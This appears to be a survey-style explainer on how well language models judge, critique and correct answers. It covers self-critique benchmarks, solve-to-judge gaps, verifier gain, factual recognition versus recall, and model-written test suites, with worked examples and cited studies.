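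Self-critique lowered the average score of every model except o1-mini, which gained 3.3 points. Part of that gain may have come from a second chance at questions that o1-mini should have got right the first time. It solved only 20.1% of the college mathematics questions directly, while the other five models solved between 40% and 46%, and self-critique raised its score to 44.1%. On GPQA, self-critique lowered o1-mini's score by 23.1 points.

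A model could ignore the given solution, work out its own answer, and present it as a correction. The benchmark would then measure the ability to solve the problem rather than to critique a solution. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this by prompting the model to keep the original steps up to the first error and continue from there. Experts checked 100 critiques by hand and found that 98 followed the required format.

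That check shows that the critique comes before the new solution, but a model can work out its own answer while it is supposed to be reading the old one. One published example is hard to classify because the critique found the error, but the new answer didn't depend on that finding. Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, Shawn takes 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The model first answered 9 because it rounded two shares of 2.5 lawns down to 2. Its self-critique correctly objected to the rounding. The correction then dropped the original method and got 10 by adding up the three mowing rates, although it could have added the unrounded shares of 2.5, 2.5 and 5.

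The averages don't settle whether the critics found the errors either, but they do show that the models didn't just ignore the given solutions and solve every question afresh. If they had, their cross-critique scores would have matched their direct scores. Four of the six did worse than that, Qwen2.5-72B-Math by 8.9 points, and would have done better to ignore the solutions. So the given solutions clearly influenced the models, mostly for the worse.

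A failed correction is also ambiguous. The critic that noticed the offer on pens but miscounted the free ones gets no point, even though it found the error. When Tang and colleagues gave three of the models only wrong solutions, the models corrected between 74% and 85% on GSM8K but less than 20% on olympiad problems. In some of the olympiad failures, the model may have found the error but been unable to solve the problem. Half the solutions in the main benchmark are correct and need no repair, so for those the score mostly measures whether the critic leaves a correct answer alone.

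So the correction score measures usefulness more than critique. It is relevant to someone who wants better answers, but it doesn't show whether an improvement came from the model's judgment or its mathematical ability.

### Do verdicts improve the final answer?

Whether a critic's reasons matter depends on how its verdict is used. Filtering only requires deciding which answers to discard, so it produces a positive verifier gain whenever the critic accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, even if its reasons are bad. Revision is more demanding because the model has to identify what to change.

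Luo and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each GSM8K question and took the most frequent one. When the samples disagreed enough, they first had the model judge its own answers and removed those it rejected. Compared with voting on all the answers, this filter raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4, from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2, and from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT. GPT-4's net gain was about five of the 1,319 test questions, but it had missed only about 55 without the filter.

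A little arithmetic shows when a filter like this can help. Suppose 40 samples give the wrong price of $36 for the pens and 32 give the right price of $27. The vote picks $36. If the critic accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, about 24 votes for $36 survive and about 29 for $27, so the outcome flips. In general, the filter overturns a wrong majority when

correctness rate × TPR ÷ (1 − TNR) > 1

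Here the correctness rate is 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2. Even a lenient critic can change the result of a close vote, but not the result for a question with 4 right samples and 80 copies of one wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that the critic rejects a popular wrong answer as often as any other, which is optimistic when the critic and the generator are the same model.

In an early study of revision, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review and revise their own answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct their reasoning, and their answers sometimes got worse.

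A reasonable critic can still lower accuracy when a model revises the answers the critic rejects. The example critic used earlier to compare scoring formulas judged 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and rejected 4 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. If the model then revises all 12, fixes 3 of the wrong answers and gets the 4 right ones wrong, accuracy drops from 80% to 79%, even though two thirds of the rejections were justified.

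In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) got a more hopeful result with a different set-up. They planted errors in a model's reasoning while it was still working on the problem. A range of open models often recovered within the same reply, sometimes by explicitly correcting the error and sometimes by continuing with the right value without mentioning the error. Noticing an error in the middle of a calculation may be easier than reviewing a finished answer, though planted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own.

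An experiment on programming supports the same conclusion. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen3 models to write programs, but replaced 20% of the training tasks with judging tasks. In these, the model earned a reward if its verdict on a program matched the label, whatever reasons it gave. The 4B model scored 59.0 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 56.6 for the same model trained only on writing programs. The researchers used that test to choose which version of the model to keep, so the figure is slightly inflated, but the average over all the programming tests also rose, from 45.7 to 47.2. When the model was trained only on judging tasks, the average fell to 44.5.

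However, Ruan and colleagues found no improvement when the trained model used its verdicts to choose among its own finished programs. It wrote ten programs for each problem, judged each one 64 times, and submitted the one with the most favourable verdicts. The researchers conclude that practice in judging makes the model reason more carefully before it commits to an answer, but that the model can't review the result once that reasoning is gone.

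The training labels may partly explain this. To allow for tests that timed out, the researchers labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. The model may therefore have learned to approve almost correct programs, which are the ones a critic has to reject when it chooses among ten serious attempts.

Choosing among finished attempts can work with a more sensitive score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the work of AI agents two attempts at a time. The critic rates each attempt on a 20-point scale, and the method averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the critic assigns to each. Two attempts that would both have been rated 17 can therefore still get slightly different scores. The method then averages these scores over several criteria and eight repetitions.

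On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task and the critic chose one. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the critic's choice succeeded 86.5%. A perfect chooser would have reached 92.1%, so the critic captured a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix, the critic chose among one attempt each from three different models. This raised the success rate from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%. Always using the best of the three models would have scored 76.8%, which is about a third of the critic's improvement over the average.

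In these tests the critic chooses between attempts and never has to call one correct, but they do show that a critic can notice an error and still fail to score the attempt lower. In one Terminal-Bench task, two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other never ran that comparison, tested its query on a new database it had created, and failed the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably noticed the difference in its written analysis, but described it as if one attempt were just a bit cleaner. When asked for an ordinary rating from 1 to 5, it gave both attempts the same mark in 88 of 100 runs. With the averaged 20-point score, the successful attempt scored higher in 77 runs and lower in 23.

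## Does a model that can solve a problem judge answers to it well?

Models that answer more questions correctly are usually better critics. But a model often misjudges answers to problems it has solved. In a test of 12 models, each misjudged answers to between 14% and 37% of the questions it had solved. It is less clear whether a model can judge answers to problems it can't solve, and what looks like the best evidence for this ability mostly measures something else.

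### Comparing models

Lin and colleagues had 15 general-purpose models answer the questions in their CriticBench and also judge the benchmark's fixed set of answers. (Two more models, trained specially as critics, only judged.) The two scores rose together in a roughly straight line, with each extra point in answering going with about one extra point in judging. Here are seven of the models, all prompted with worked examples. The critic score is F1 for detecting errors, on which random verdicts would have scored 50.80:

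| Model | Questions answered correctly | Score as a critic |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13b | 39.37 | 32.47 |
| Vicuna-33b | 42.27 | 51.83 |
| Phi-2 | 45.23 | 25.78 |
| Mistral-7b | 47.37 | 55.70 |
| LLaMA-2-70b chat | 51.53 | 59.92 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 55.53 | 52.48 |
| GPT-4 | 74.33 | 86.04 |

Across all 15 models, these scores have a correlation of about 0.80, where 1 would mean they fall exactly on a rising straight line. GPT-4 was far ahead on both tasks, and without it the correlation drops to 0.67.

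Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, is the clearest exception. It answered about as many questions correctly as Mistral-7b, but its score as a critic was less than half of Mistral-7b's. Lin and colleagues suspect that the cause is its training data, mostly selected web pages, textbooks and synthetic exercises meant to teach reasoning and knowledge. Phi-2 may also be lenient, since this F1 score is low for critics that rarely reject answers. If its rejections were no better than chance, a score of 25.78 would mean that it rejected about one wrong answer in six.

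Training can also make a model better at judging answers but worse at solving problems. The chat version of LLaMA-2-70b, which Meta trained further on human feedback, scored four points lower than the original at answering questions but seven points higher as a critic. The two specially trained critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, which have only 13 billion parameters each, scored 65.29 and 61.11 without worked examples, while GPT-3.5 scored 51.44.

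These models date from 2023 and early 2024. The link between solving problems and judging answers was weaker among the stronger models that wrote and judged proofs for AdvancedMathBench in 2026.

### Comparing questions

Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't mean that each model judges well on the questions it can solve, so Lin and colleagues compared the questions each model answered correctly with those it judged correctly. The two sets overlapped more for larger models but never matched. Models correctly judged answers to some questions they couldn't solve and misjudged answers to some they could.

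A correct verdict on a question the model can't solve is weak evidence of skill, because a coin toss would give the right verdict on half of such questions. It is more surprising when a model can solve a question but misjudges an answer to it, since someone who knows that the pens cost $27 should easily reject an answer of $36.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models, unlike people, may be able to generate impressive output without being equally able to understand it. Experiments with language and images supported this hypothesis, though the results varied by task. The hypothesis covers understanding in general, and marking answers right or wrong is only one part of that.

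Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured the mismatch for individual questions and called it the solve-to-judge gap:

solve-to-judge gap = P(model misjudges | model can solve the question)

If a model solves 80 of 100 questions and misjudges the answers to 20 of those 80, its gap is 25%. The critics in this study saw two answers to each question and had to pick the better one, so a model that guessed would have a gap of 50%.

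The questions came from MATH, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge in many subjects. The average gap across the three tests ranged from 13.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to judge by reasoning at length to 37.3% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

In one of the problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved on its own but misjudged, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1. The task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting the numbers gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10.

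Qwen2.5-7B then compared two answers. One halved the 4 instead of doubling it and arrived at the point (2, 2), with a sum of 4. The other used the correct method and arrived at (8, 2). Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first answer had adjusted the coordinates appropriately and that (8, 2) didn't follow from the transformation. It chose the first answer, although it could derive (8, 2) itself.

### How much does solving the question help?

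The gap alone doesn't show whether being able to solve a question helps a model judge it. For that, one also needs to know how the model judges questions it fails to solve. This can be worked out from the solving rates, judging rates and gaps that Sun and colleagues report, assuming that all three come from the same questions. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-32B and for a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason at length:

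| Model and test | Questions solved | Judged correctly when solved | Judged correctly when not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU-Pro | 73% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 46% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH | 75% | 75% | 68% |
| DeepSeek version, MMLU-Pro | 82% | 83% | 60% |
| DeepSeek version, GPQA | 72% | 76% | 42% |
| DeepSeek version, MATH | 91% | 93% | 94% |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the models judged answers much better when they could solve the question. When they couldn't, they did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. On MATH, solving the question made much less difference. The 94% in the last row is based on only about 45 questions, and the model may have failed some of them through a slip it would not repeat. Still, Qwen2.5-32B judged answers correctly on 68% of the MATH questions it hadn't solved, well above the 50% expected from guessing. MATH may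 differ because a flaw in a mathematical derivation is often visible on the page, while a false statement about chemistry may look just like a true one.

Two features of the study probably make the gap look bigger than it is. The first is that models can get answers right by luck. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone gets about a quarter of them right. Qwen2.5-7B got 32.0% right. If it guessed evenly whenever it didn't know, it knew the answer to only about 9% of the questions, and more than two thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses. It is therefore unsurprising that it misjudged 44.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. MATH problems usually have no options to guess from, so the MATH figures are more reliable, and Qwen2.5-7B's gap there was still 33.7%.

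The other problem is that Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to choose the better response by considering helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. A model could follow those instructions and prefer a wrong answer that was better presented. But the comments on the graph problem were about correctness, so the prompt can't explain every failure.

Sun and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training Qwen2.5-7B to solve each question before judging the two answers. Half of the reward was for a correct solution and half for a correct choice, and the gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the choice lowered the gap to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. So practice at solving, even as part of a judging task, made the model a worse critic unless the training also rewarded correct choices.

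### Hard problems make critics reject right answers

The largest study of these questions is *Variation in Verification* (2025). Zhou and colleagues used 15 models both as generators and as critics. They took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge problems and 901 problems on reasoning about short texts from 12 existing benchmarks. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the 15 models' average success rate was used to measure the problem's difficulty. Every critic then judged eight answers from each generator to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible.

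Critics accepted more of the correct answers when the problems were easier, in all three subjects. But difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected.

The critiques suggest that this happens because critics often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. On a hard problem, the critic's own answer is more likely to be wrong, and the critic then rejects a correct answer because the two don't match. To check this explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for solving mistakes in critiques by GPT-4o. On hard problems, it found one in 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected an answer.

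A simplified critic shows why this hurts the TPR much more than the TNR. Suppose that the critic only solves the problem and accepts an answer if it matches its own. Let *p* be the chance that the critic solves the problem, and let *m* be the chance that a critic with a wrong answer has the same wrong answer as the generator. Then

- TPR = p
- TNR = 1 − (1 − p)m

If *m* is 0.2, a critic that solves 90% of the problems has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 98%. On harder problems, where it solves only 40%, its TPR falls to 40% but its TNR falls only to 88%. The TNR falls less because a critic that gets a problem wrong will still usually reject another wrong answer to it.

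The exception is when the critic and the generator are likely to make the same mistake. If both overlook the free pens, both get $36 and the critic accepts the answer. Wrong answers are also more likely to match when a question has few options. With three options, a critic that always picks a wrong one will reject every correct answer and accept the half of the wrong answers that match its own. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason critics scored below 50% on the hardest text-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

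In practice, critics do more than compare answers with their own. In more than half of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found no solving mistake. If critics only compared answers, they would also reject almost every wrong answer to an easy problem, because they would have the right answer to compare it with. They often accept these wrong answers, and how often depends largely on who wrote them.

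### Strong generators make errors that are harder to catch

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured the TNR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same decline appeared for nearly all critics and in all three subjects. The TPR changed much less and was slightly higher for strong generators.

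Weak generators often contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong, or stop without giving an answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for these faults and found fewer in answers from stronger generators. A strong generator might instead overlook one case at the start and reason correctly from there. The critic reads a coherent argument and finds nothing wrong with the later steps.

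Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the effect, though, because problems with such keys easily pass the rule that every generator must have got them wrong at least once. On these problems, a strong generator's "wrong" answer is more likely than a weaker one's to be correct, and a critic loses a point for accepting it. The study doesn't report how many keys were faulty, but they would have to be very common among the selected problems to explain a drop from 68% to 17% alone.

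Like the other critics, two models that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" mode, accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer errors by strong generators. Unlike the other critics, they also rejected more wrong answers on easier problems. Perhaps a model that reasons at length is more likely to use its own solution to reject a persuasive wrong answer.

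### When the critic's own ability matters

Across all problems, Zhou and colleagues found, as Lin and colleagues had, that models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. This pattern changed when they sorted the problems by difficulty.

On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, a critic's solving rate and its balanced accuracy had a correlation above 0.9. However, large differences in solving rate went with only small differences in balanced accuracy. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about 50% had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

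On harder problems, with an average success rate of 20% to 30%, greater solving ability made no visible difference to how well the better critics judged answers. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the mathematics problems in this range and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues think that a critic has to be able to solve a problem fairly reliably before its solving ability helps it judge answers, and that none of these models was good enough at solving the harder problems.

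Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to judge answers to it well either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracies as critics were about 10 points apart. They differed in how well they used the right answer in judging, or in how well they spotted a subtle mistake in someone else's reasoning.

These patterns affect how useful a critic is as a filter. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter answers by Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering cut the larger model's lead in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. For strong generators, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o did little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

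### Can a model judge what it cannot solve?

Sun and colleagues argue that a model's solving ability limits its judging. When they gave the critics the correct answer to each question, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better response 94.5% of the time, up from 66.7%, and the other models also improved. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used human labels on model answers, including answers to finance questions, to study critics. According to Zhou and colleagues, that study found that a critic's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself.

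Being unable to solve a question clearly makes it harder to judge answers to it, at least on tests of knowledge. But by the rates in the table above, a little over half of Qwen2.5-32B's misjudgments were on questions it had solved, where the answer key gave it something it could already work out. So the jump from 66.7% to 94.5% doesn't show that the critics had failed because they couldn't solve the questions.

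The opposing view is that a critic doesn't need to solve the problem, because finding one specific flaw is enough to reject an answer. If a proof depends on the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, anyone who knows that 9 is 3 × 3 can reject it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a testing method on this idea, to compare models even on mathematics that no human can fully check.

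Marro and colleagues tested eight models in 44 areas of mathematics. One model writes a question and another answers it. The first model then accepts the answer or claims it contains a specific error. If it claims an error, the two models debate the claim for up to five turns each. The remaining models vote on whether the claim is right, and if they disagree, a human decides.

Marro and colleagues afterwards used GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all eight models, as a stand-in for the truth. GPT-5.4 judged only 15.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers correct, yet the two models' verdicts matched on 95.3% of critiques. Marro and colleagues conclude that a model can check claims about errors without being able to produce correct answers.

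However, the 95.3% agreement is high mostly because one verdict was much more common than the other. The study also reports an F1 of 0.976 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is compatible with 95.3% agreement only if nearly all of the agreement was on one verdict, with agreement on the other making up at most about 3% of all cases. A program that always gave the common verdict would therefore have agreed with GPT-5.4 at least 92% of the time, and might have beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo. Agreement also seems to be a poor measure of ability, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about 97% of the questions correctly.

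The common verdict was probably that the claimed error was real. In the main experiment, the voting models upheld 566 such claims, rejected 10, and left 44 for humans to decide.

The voters' task was also much easier than judging an answer unaided. They saw the claimed error, an explanation of it and the debate, in which the model defending the answer could admit the mistake. Their instructions said that such an admission confirms the claim. In one published case, an answer confused two measures of an operator's size (the Hilbert–Schmidt norm and the trace norm). The critic pointed this out and the defender conceded. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only voter to side with the defender, even though it wrote in its reasoning that the criticism was valid.

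Checking a claimed error is useful in itself because it could let people or weaker models settle disputes between stronger ones. But someone has to find the error first, and the 95.3% figure doesn't measure how many errors went unnoticed. To look for signs of missed errors, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare answers to the same question that no one had proved wrong. The two answers contradicted each other in 14.5% to 18.3% of the pairs that included one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must have been wrong, and the model that judged it had missed the error.

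## When is judging easier than answering, and when is it harder?

Judging is easier than answering when a critic can test an answer without redoing the work behind it. A critic can test a completed Sudoku grid this way, but usually not a date of birth. Judging can be harder when a question has many acceptable answers, because a generator has to produce only one of them, while a critic has to be able to recognise them all.

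### Checking and finding

A completed Sudoku grid is right if it keeps the given digits and every row, column and box contains each digit once. Checking that takes 27 quick inspections, while filling in the grid can take an hour. 3SAT is a logic puzzle that is also easier to check than to solve. The solver gets a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" and has to find values of the letters that meet them all. Anyone can check a proposed set of values by reading down the list, but the number of possible sets doubles with each extra letter.

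The P versus NP question is whether such puzzles are harder to solve than to check. It was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists expect the answer to be yes.

Solving 3SAT turned out to be easier than many had assumed. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proved that the work grows more slowly than any fixed exponential in the number of letters. This doesn't yet give a practical shortcut. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined a similar algorithm from OpenAI and calculated that it tries every possibility on any puzzle small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

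Even for one puzzle, whether a quick check exists depends on what the answer claims:

| Proposed answer | What accepting it takes | What rejecting it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A completed Sudoku grid | Inspecting every row, column and box | One repeated digit |
| "This 3SAT puzzle has no solution" | Ruling out every set of values | One set of values that works |
| "This is the shortest route through these towns" | Ruling out every shorter route | One shorter route |
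| A proof | Checking every step | One step that fails |
| A person's date of birth | Knowing the date | Knowing the date, or a fact that conflicts with it |

The longer a sound proof is, the less likely a critic is to accept it, because the critic must accept every step. If it wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will accept a sound proof of 50 steps only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To reject a proof with one bad step, it only has to notice that step, however long the proof is.

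### Nine kinds of task

Lu and colleagues compared judging across nine sets of questions. Two contain mathematics problems, from GSM8K and from AIME, a contest for American high-school students. Three contain program-generated puzzles: Sudoku, 3SAT and the multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers). The other four test knowledge. CSQA covers common sense, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and the other two are the science and social-science parts of MMLU, a broad academic exam.

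The critics were 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy relative to the generators' was higher on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and 3SAT than on the four knowledge tests and matrix multiplication, and filtering out the answers they rejected also brought larger gains. Lu and colleagues explain that Sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve but can be checked quickly, whereas judging a factual answer requires essentially the same knowledge as giving one.

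The explanation for the puzzles is doubtful because they were tiny, and finding a solution becomes hard only in much larger ones. Each Sudoku grid had only 12 empty cells, so filling them in may take less effort than checking all 27 rows, columns and boxes. The 3SAT puzzles had at most eight letters and eight conditions. Random true/false values meet a condition on three different letters seven times out of eight, so they would meet all eight conditions about a third of the time.

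A more likely reason is that a judge can often spot mistakes in puzzles and mathematics, such as a repeated digit, just by reading the answer, but can rarely spot factual errors that way.

The format of the tests may also explain part of the difference. The four knowledge tests are normally multiple-choice, and the four sets where judging did well are not. A model that guesses throughout can score about 25% on questions with four options and close to 0% on AIME, but it can get half its verdicts right on both, so judging would look better relative to answering on AIME. Verifier gain doesn't have this flaw, and it divided the tasks in the same way. Matrix multiplication also fell into the weaker group without being multiple-choice, so format can't be the whole explanation.

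Critics were generally more accurate on the sets where generators were more accurate. When the critic and the generator were different models, filtering also brought larger gains on those sets, although there were fewer errors to remove. AIME didn't fit this pattern, possibly because some models were trained on similar problems.

Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, contrary to Lu and colleagues' claim that there is "no such shortcut". To check whether A × B = C, it chooses a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes about *n*² steps for *n* × *n* matrices. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so ten independent rounds have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing a wrong product.

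The ordinary way of multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Faster methods exist, but OpenAI proved in November 2026 that none can take fewer than about *n*^2.25 steps. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses this result. For large matrices, then, checking a product provably takes fewer steps than finding it. Nobody has proved the same for Sudoku.

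The test even helps a little with 4 × 4 matrices. The full product takes 64 multiplications, and one round of the test takes 16. A critic could instead use those 16 multiplications to recompute four of the 16 entries. That would catch a single wrong entry a quarter of the time, while the test would catch it half the time.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

People can find it easier to judge a fact than to produce it, since they often recognise a name that they couldn't have recalled. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied whether the same is true of language models. They call the difference between judging and producing facts the factual generation-verification gap. They distinguish it from a computational gap, as in Sudoku, and an aesthetic gap, where a model may prefer writing that is better than any it can produce.

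To control what the models had seen, the researchers invented 150 facts, one being that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then trained eight open models on ten rewordings of each fact. As training went on, they tested whether each model could name the cure, confirm the right cure, and reject a wrong one.

All the models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model's judgments could be well above chance while its answers were almost never right. More training usually closed the gap, but it never closed for the smallest Phi-4 model.

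The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. This happened in every model family at both sizes.

In the last phase, the researchers replaced the original answer with a new one in all the training sentences and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one and almost never the old one. But when asked to judge answers, they accepted both, so they were worse at judging than at answering. None of the training sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong, and real news reports seldom state this either.

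Davidson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using facts that the web covers to different degrees. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. With very little coverage, the models could neither give nor judge the answers. With somewhat more, they could judge answers they couldn't give, and with plenty they could do both. They could do both for recent S&P 500 values but not for the lottery numbers of any year.

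More reasoning didn't close the gap. The overall quality of verdicts stayed about the same, and OpenAI's models became more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. The gap was wider in smaller models. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model, usually declined to answer questions about the less-covered facts but still judged statements about them.

Models also still confused current facts with outdated ones. When asked whether a song had held a certain Billboard chart position in a given week, they were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

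Davidson and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that judging helps little on factual questions, but the two studies used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements themselves, and they note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Lu and colleagues used wrong answers that models had given, and a critic with similar training may find those answers plausible for the same reasons the models did. A model may therefore recognise more facts than it can recall and still be poor at catching other models' mistakes.

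### Subtracting one score from another

The difference between a model's judging score and its answering score can be a misleading measure of how much easier judging is, because guessing is right far more often on verdicts than on open answers.

GPT-5.4's results on basketball games from around 2013 are a good example. It gave the right score for 50% of the games, accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Here are three ways to calculate the gap from these figures:

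| Calculation | Judging | Answering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 84 | 50 | +34 |
| Balanced accuracy minus the 50 points for guessing | 34 | 50 | −16 |
| The same, doubled so that a perfect critic scores 100 | 68 | 50 | +18 |

Davidson and colleagues' formal definition corrects for guessing as in the second row. If a share α of the statements the critic sees are wrong, then

judging score = (1 − α) × TPR + α × TNR − max(α, 1 − α)

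The last term is the score a critic would get by always giving the more common verdict. For example, if 90% of the statements are true, a critic has to score above 90% to get any credit.

This puts the guessing level at zero, but it also lowers the highest possible score. With equal numbers of right and wrong statements, a perfect critic scores 50 and a perfect generator scores 100, so a model that never made a mistake would have a gap of −50. Doubling the judging score, as in the third row, restores the maximum to 100. If GPT-5.4 either recognises a score or guesses, it recognised 68% of them and could recall 50%.

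Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had earlier given a formal definition that avoids the problem by comparing answers with answers:

generation-verification gap = average quality of the answers after weighting them by the critic's scores − average quality before

If the critic gives only verdicts and the weighting removes every rejected answer, this gap is the same as verifier gain. A critic that judges by coin toss has an expected gap of zero on both multiple-choice and open questions. But like verifier gain, the gap depends on how many mistakes the generator makes.

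Song and colleagues mainly studied models judging their own answers before the further training that turns models into assistants. They found that a version of the gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in initial training. Lu and colleagues report that Song's team also found that models could use their own verdicts to improve their results on Sudoku but not on factual recall.

The benefit can also depend on how someone uses the verdicts. Davidson and colleagues imagine that two people disagree about one of the 2013 basketball scores and that one of them is right. If GPT-5.4 judges both claims, and neither verdict affects the other, it should accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Asking it for the score directly would give the right answer half the time.

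### Detecting a flaw without describing it

Judging whether an answer is correct can be easier than critiquing it. Saunders and colleagues treated answering, judging and critiquing as separate tasks and compared how well models did each. They called answering "generating" and judging "discriminating."

A model's skill can differ between any two of these abilities. A model that discriminates better than it generates can recognize some of its own bad answers. One that discriminates better than it critiques can tell that an answer is bad but doesn't explain why. For example, it would mark the $36 price for the 12 pens wrong without mentioning the free ones.

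Saunders and colleagues were most concerned about this last gap because they wanted models to help people evaluate work that is hard to check. A person can check the step that a critique identifies as wrong, but has to take a verdict without an explanation on trust. Their models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But the measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not, or did not, put into words.

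Part of any such gap may come from verdicts that are correct by luck. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in Kwok and colleagues' experiment, described the decisive difference between two attempts but usually gave both the same mark.

### When the critic has to write the standard

In the cases so far, someone other than the model had decided what counts as a correct answer. Developers now also ask models to write the answer keys and test programs used to judge other models' work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this task with ordinary judging.

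In their simplest experiment, the model saw a list of 15 words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. It either judged each word separately or wrote out all the words that fit. Both tasks had the same right answer and the same scoring formula, so the comparison avoids unequal guessing levels. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

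When the models wrote a short program to apply the rule instead of listing the words, F1 rose to about 0.99, which shows that they had interpreted the rule correctly. Their errors came from producing the complete list in one go, without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason, its gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01.

Programming tasks are harder because they rarely come with a rule that a model can copy into a test. The models judged programs with an F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Reasoning reduced the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

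A test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return. The models mostly chose useful inputs but got the outputs wrong. If a model writes a test for the pen shop's pricing program and forgets the free pens, the test will list $36 as the correct price for 12 pens and reject every correct program. After the researchers corrected the expected outputs, the tests still caught 94% of wrong programs.

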